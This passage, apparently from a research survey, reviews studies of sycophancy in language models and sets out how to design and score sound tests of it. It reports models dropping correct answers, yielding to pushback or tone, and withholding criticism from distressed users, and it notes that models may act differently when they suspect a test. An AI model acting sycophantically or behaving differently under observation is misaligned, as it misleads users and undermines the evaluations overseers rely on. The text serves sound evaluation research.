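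Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. They ran three open models on questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. Then they copied the output of one head from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the original answer recovered. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's. The recovery is

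$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{copied}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, the head accounts for half of the change.

In Llama-3.1-8B, mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion however the user expressed it. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user gave the opinion after the model's first answer, or when the user only described the wrong answer, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". But only four stayed the same when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and named no alternative. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they help to suppress it.

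This doesn't contradict the pruning experiment, because Shapira and colleagues used examples of both kinds to choose their 1,000 weights, which could have included parts of two mechanisms. If the mechanisms differ, a developer who trains a model not to adopt users' wrong answers may leave it just as vulnerable to "Are you sure?" But both experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may work differently.

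Small changes of wording also matter in much larger models. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. The models said yes 27 percentage points more often on average when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 103 of them differed in this direction. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more than they did with a neutral question, by 24 points on average. Many newer models agreed less with "right?" than with the neutral question, so a test that compared only those two wordings would make them look healthily resistant to a user seeking agreement.

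The newer models therefore seem to resist a particular phrasing, or something that usually comes with it, rather than the user's preference itself. Parikh warns that if developers have trained models on requests like "right?", a test that always uses this phrase will make the problem look fixed. These requests asked for confirmation on matters of taste and personal choice, so they show that testing a single wording can mislead, but not whether a model would abandon a correct answer.

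A user's feelings can have a similar effect. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The models first evaluated each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same post as a message from the user. When replying to the user, they dropped between 28 and 46 percent of their critical judgments. Some of that change may have come from the difference in prompts, since only the first asked for an evaluation.

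The effect of emotion is easier to interpret because the researchers could add emotion without changing anything else. Models withheld critical judgments 12.9 points more often on average when the system described the user as lonely, and 7.8 points more often when it described the user as joyful. In a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, models often avoided disagreement by taking no position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the system supplied the description, but withheld criticism of users' conduct 16 points more often when users themselves said they were distressed.

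Lasonen-Aarnio gives the example of someone who snaps at people only when she is very tired and hungry. Such a person may have a disposition to snap in just those conditions. A model could likewise tend to give way only to unhappy users, and a test in which every user is calm would not reveal that tendency.

The subject of the disagreement may also affect how models respond. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked for answers on a seven-point scale. When given an argument for a position one or two points away from their own, the models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards it. When the position was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way. On 17 factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no clear effect of distance. So few questions provide only weak evidence that models treat facts differently,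 but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about moral dilemmas will hold for questions about capital cities.

The same researchers presented models with a view they had not favoured and varied whose view the prompt said it was. GPT-4o adopted it 91 percent of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44 percent when it was the user's and 17 percent when it was another AI's. These gaps were much smaller in newer models. Group pressure also affected models differently. The two least capable models lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them, while the others mostly kept their initial view when two of three peers disagreed, and some yielded only when all three did.

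Most of these dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so Wang and Koch can't tell us which changes of mind were mistakes. But the number of opponents and the distance between two views are poor guides to how strong an argument is. If a model responds to these factors, a tester who always uses one opponent with a moderately different view will miss part of its disposition.

### Designing a sound test

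A test needs wrong first answers as well as right ones, because otherwise it can't measure discrimination. It also needs challenges with different amounts of support. The user might simply deny the answer, name another one, give an argument or quote a credible source. If the tester applies all four to 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and writes each in five ways, there are

$$400 \times 4 \times 5 = 8{,}000$$

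conversations. Some of the arguments and sources used against wrong answers should point to a different wrong answer. Without these, a model could do well on wrong answers by accepting whatever the user proposes.

The wrong answers should preferably be the model's own. If a tester writes "Istanbul" in advance as the model's answer for the capital of Turkey, a model that knows the right answer may drop it easily. This wouldn't show how the model treats mistakes it makes itself.

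Tests need to vary the forcefulness of a challenge separately from the evidence or reasons it gives. Alnasser and colleagues wrote six types of challenge, aimed at such things as the truth of a claim, the evidence for it or the model's right to give advice, and wrote each type in three strengths. A mild challenge to a fact was "I don't think that's quite right", and a strong one was "That's completely false." The strong version contains no more evidence than the mild one, so a model that gives way to it more often is probably responding to tone. Testers could find out whether the model responds to reasons by putting the same reason in both a mild and a forceful message.

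A polite reply can also be mistaken for a concession. Across 14 models, Alnasser and colleagues found that replies validated the user 85 percent of the time but kept the original claim 65 percent of the time. Of the replies that contained an apology, 59 percent kept the claim. A scorer should therefore record what happened to the answer separately from whether the model apologised. Judging what happened to the answer can be difficult. Two people who sorted replies by whether the claim was kept, softened, dropped or replaced agreed on only 69 percent of them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they leave out replies that soften a claim or admit doubt.

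The comparison condition needs as much care as the challenge, because its wording can change the measured effect. In Parikh's study, adding "right?" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement by 19 points when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" but by 51 points when it was "Should I go with Luna?" When the prompt named both cats, Haiku agreed with only 2 percent of the neutral questions, so its agreement could barely fall. A tester who used only one of these wordings would misjudge the size of the effect. Models ranked fairly similarly across wordings, so comparisons between models are more reliable than a single model's score.

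Even a well-designed test may miss some habits, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in use.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that a model holds firm in 80 of 100 independent trials. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if we repeated the test, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04.$$

If a model holds firm in 80 of 100 trials, its true rate is roughly between 72 and 88 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval that extends about two standard errors either way. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many trials. A perfect record is also less informative than it looks, because a model that gives way 3 percent of the time has nearly a 5 percent chance of holding firm in all 100 trials.

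We need more data to measure discrimination because both rates are uncertain. If the model holds firm on 80 of 100 right answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones, the estimated difference is 20 points, but the range is about 8 to 32. At the lower end, the model would hardly discriminate between right and wrong answers.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten reruns of each of ten questions give 100 replies, but a model that holds firm once on a question will often do so again. If $m$ is the number of reruns per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same question, the variance is larger than before by a factor of

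$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten reruns and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 100 replies give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 62 to 98 percent. Adding questions usually reveals more about the disposition than adding reruns. Parikh accounts for the correlation by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions, and then of the replies to each one, to see how much the results vary.

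### Scoring by truth or by prior support

A tester can score a model's replies by truth, giving a mark if the model ends up with the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues instead judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, because the model couldn't have used the answer key.

Suppose that a question has two options and the model has a 70 percent chance of being right. A source that is right 90 percent of the time then names the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is right this time is

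$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79,$$

so the support favours switching. Over 100 such cases, a model that always switches would get about 79 right, while one that always holds firm would get 21. Scoring by truth therefore picks out the better disposition, but it also marks about 21 of the switches as mistakes, although they had exactly as much support as the others.

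This agreement depends on the test using sources that are as accurate as they appear. When Shapira and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of a source, every answer it endorsed was wrong, even when they described it as right 90 percent of the time. This was a reasonable way to find out what influences the models, but scoring models on the same cases would reward them for ignoring good sources. Lasonen-Aarnio's test has the same weakness if the evaluator chooses abnormal cases, because it awards points for true beliefs and averages the points.

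Scoring by support requires knowing how likely the first answer was to be right. If the model had a 95 percent chance of being right in the same example, the probability that the source was right would fall to 32 percent, and the model should keep its answer. A tester can estimate this chance from the model's record on similar questions, but deciding which questions are similar raises the generality problem again. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule only as an ideal, because we rarely know the probabilities in real conversations. They also leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise.

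Scoring answers for truth and scoring them for support by the evidence can give different results, even over a very large number of trials. Siscoe discusses a patient with a brain lesion whose only mental effect is to make him believe he has a brain lesion. A doctor runs tests and mistakenly tells him he doesn't have one, but he can't stop believing it. He would score perfectly on truth however often the case was repeated, because the lesion never produces a false belief. He would score badly on support, because he ignores good medical evidence. A developer could produce something similar by training a model to answer "Canberra" to every question about Australia's capital, whatever evidence the user offered.

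Both scores are therefore worth recording for each reply. Suppose two models each end up with 80 correct answers out of 100. The first model's 20 errors came from trusting atlases with misprints, and the second's came from rejecting atlases that were right. The models have the same score for truth, but only the second needs to learn to give atlases more weight.
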